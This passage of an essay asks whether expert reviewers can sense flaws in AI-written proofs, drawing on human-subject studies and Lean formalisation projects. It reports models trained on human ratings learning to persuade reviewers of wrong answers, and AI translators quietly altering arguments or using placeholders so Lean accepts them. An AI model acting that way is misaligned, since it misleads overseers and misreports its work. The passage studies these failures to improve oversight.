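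Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 of these questions. They were right 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. Taking longer didn't help. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but these popular answers were right only about 40 percent of the time. Participants scored 38 percent on reasoning by the model DeepSeek-R1 and 21 percent, worse than guessing, on reasoning by Qwen-3.

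People who were already familiar with such reasoning texts did no better than people who weren't, because reliable intuition requires feedback as well as practice. Someone who reads a thousand of these texts gets plenty of practice but never finds out what the model would have written if a sentence had been missing.

The study is of limited use for our purposes because it used simple problems, two models from 2025 and no specialists. More importantly, it tested whether people could tell which steps influenced the model's answer, not whether they could spot errors. A reader can see that 3 × 60 isn't 200 without knowing whether the model used that line. The result therefore casts doubt on an overseer who says "the system went wrong because of what it assumed in its fourth sentence", but much less on a referee who says that a conclusion doesn't follow, since the referee is judging the written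 argument and not how the model produced it.

### Wrong answers that look right

A system's training might remove the cues a reviewer relies on. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared models before and after a standard form of training that adjusts a model using people's ratings of its answers. Participants had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Although the researchers had not tried to produce deception, the training made the models better at convincing participants but no better at the tasks. Participants accepted wrong answers more often after the models' training, by 24 percent on questions about long passages and 18 percent on programming problems.

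Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and since he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease and his hunches came true. Training on approval is wicked in a different way. Bowkis and colleagues warn that it tends to leave the mistakes that reviewers miss.

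The models in that experiment are now old, and the participants had only minutes. The First Proof referees were specialists with much more time, and in 2026 they were still finding missing steps and invented theorems. This is somewhat reassuring, although they may have missed other faults.

More recent work suggests that what readers believe about an argument's author can matter more than how persuasively it is written. *Label Over Logic* (2026) measured how much lower people rated the logic of comments with fallacies than of comments without them. The difference was 1.47 points when the comments had no label, 1.28 when they were labeled as written by an AI, and 0.42 when they were labeled as written by a human. It was 0.49 with the label "Human+AI" and 1.29 with "AI+Human", so even the order of the words seems to have mattered. Language models' ratings of the same comments changed much less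 with the label.

People could detect the fallacies but mostly stopped marking them down when they thought a person had made them. An AI label didn't make them stricter than no label. For an editor, the more worrying case is a machine-written proof submitted under a mathematician's name, since the reviewer may give it the benefit of the doubt she gives her colleagues.

### Telling who wrote it

Some people have done very well in tests of a similar skill, recognizing AI-written text. *People Who Frequently Use ChatGPT for Writing Tasks Are Accurate and Robust Detectors of AI-Generated Text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) asked people whether non-fiction articles came from a human or an AI. Those who seldom used tools like ChatGPT did little better than chance. But the majority vote of five frequent users was wrong about only one article in 300, even though some of the AI articles had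 been paraphrased or rewritten to seem more human.

The five could say a good deal about how they did it. They pointed to words that AI systems overuse, and also to less definite qualities such as formality, originality and clarity. A lack of originality is much harder to point to in a text than an overused word, so their explanations of these less definite qualities are more like the reviewer's "hard steps look too easy". The reasons they gave may also not be the ones they relied on, since people can be wrong about their own cues.

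This is what we should expect if Kahneman and Klein are right. AI prose has regular features, and someone who uses a chatbot every day sees thousands of examples she knows are AI-written because she asked for them. She gets the feedback before she makes a judgement. The reviewer may read just as many proofs, but she doesn't learn at the time which ones are flawed.

Recognising AI writing also doesn't help a reviewer recognise errors in it. Everything the reviewer reads comes from an AI system, so a perfect detector of AI writing would flag all of it, including the nine correct solutions that ProofCouncil submitted in October. An overseer who is very good at noticing AI prose may mistake the feeling of recognising it for doubt about the argument, much as the overseer who tracks length mistakes tiredness for doubt.

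### Computer-checked proofs as feedback

Mathematicians normally learn of errors slowly, if at all. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is an extreme example. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 people. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced that its staff had directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the whole proof in Lean in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the work exposed many problems in the published arguments. Most were minor, such as misprints, wrong entries in tables and missing hypotheses, but 34 were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) explains that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem is true.

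If any specialist felt uneasy about that argument without knowing why, they have now been proved right, but rather late for this to help train anyone. The delay could be much shorter with AI-written proofs. The reviewer could read a paper and record her verdict, her confidence, and the section that bothers her most. An AI system could then translate the proof into Lean for checking, and she could have the result within days. After several hundred papers, she would have had feedback similar to what frequent chatbot users get every day.

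The feedback would have to be about the paper itself, though, and the formal statement may not match the one in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), an explanation for mathematicians, gives a neat example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy

> aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

when n is 3 or more. Someone might type this into Lean as a claim about all natural numbers. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. A mistake in the other direction, which makes a statement too weak, is more dangerous because the proof may then go through. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code in October, about 38 had code that didn't even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not said that it did.)

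A program can also compile without proving much. Lean has a placeholder that lets a proof temporarily assume a result, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an audit that rejected 19 of 44 compiled proofs because they relied on this placeholder. The problem is easy to deal with because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses.

A more serious difficulty for the reviewer is that the formal proof may not follow the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI system translating an argument into Lean succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may change the argument to get it accepted. They say this happened with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, whose formal version doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved. But suppose the reviewer correctly senses that a written argument is broken,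 and the translator repairs it without telling her. Once Lean accepted the repaired version, she would hear that the proof was fine and learn to ignore a feeling that was right.

The classification project shows how to avoid this. Its final version also bypasses the faulty argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, as Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Anyone who heard only that the classification had passed the check might suppose that the published argument had passed too. But the project also kept a list of the places where it had to depart from the literature, and that list is more useful for training a reviewer's judgement than knowing that the final version passed.

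Where no formal version exists, an AI checker could suggest errors for people to confirm. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a checker flagged 29 AI-written proofs as wrong, and two experts who read its analysis of each one confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms. The checker had compared those proofs with a fuller human version and treated a case they didn't need as missing. Because the experts always had the checker's analysis, the study didn't measure how many of the errors they would have found, or sensed, without it.

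None of these studies measures the ability the reviewer claims to have. To measure it, researchers would have to record people's hunches about AI-written proofs before anyone had found an error, then score them against errors confirmed later, as the mammogram studies did with first impressions. Current grading schemes make this difficult. QEDBench, for example, required a score, a justification and a marked-up copy showing where each error was, so a grader who was convinced that a proof failed but couldn't say where had no way to record that judgment.

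In at least one famous case, referees recorded a verdict on a proof and a computer later tested it. Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, in 1998. A panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but couldn't check all of it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the conjecture among the theorems that now have a complete formal proof. The referees' confidence was well placed, but this was only one proof, a human had written it, and the referees believed it was correct rather than suspecting a flaw.

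Properly testing how often a reviewer's strong convictions are right would take a lot of reading, because such convictions are rare. Under the figures we assumed earlier for the journal where 5 percent of proofs are flawed, the reviewer would feel completely convinced of a flaw in about 2 percent of papers. She would have to read about 2,500 papers to collect 50 such convictions, and the editor would still know the share that were right only to within about 12 percentage points. At the journal where 40 percent are flawed, about 400 papers would be enough, which is still far more than the 39 solutions in First Proof's second batch.
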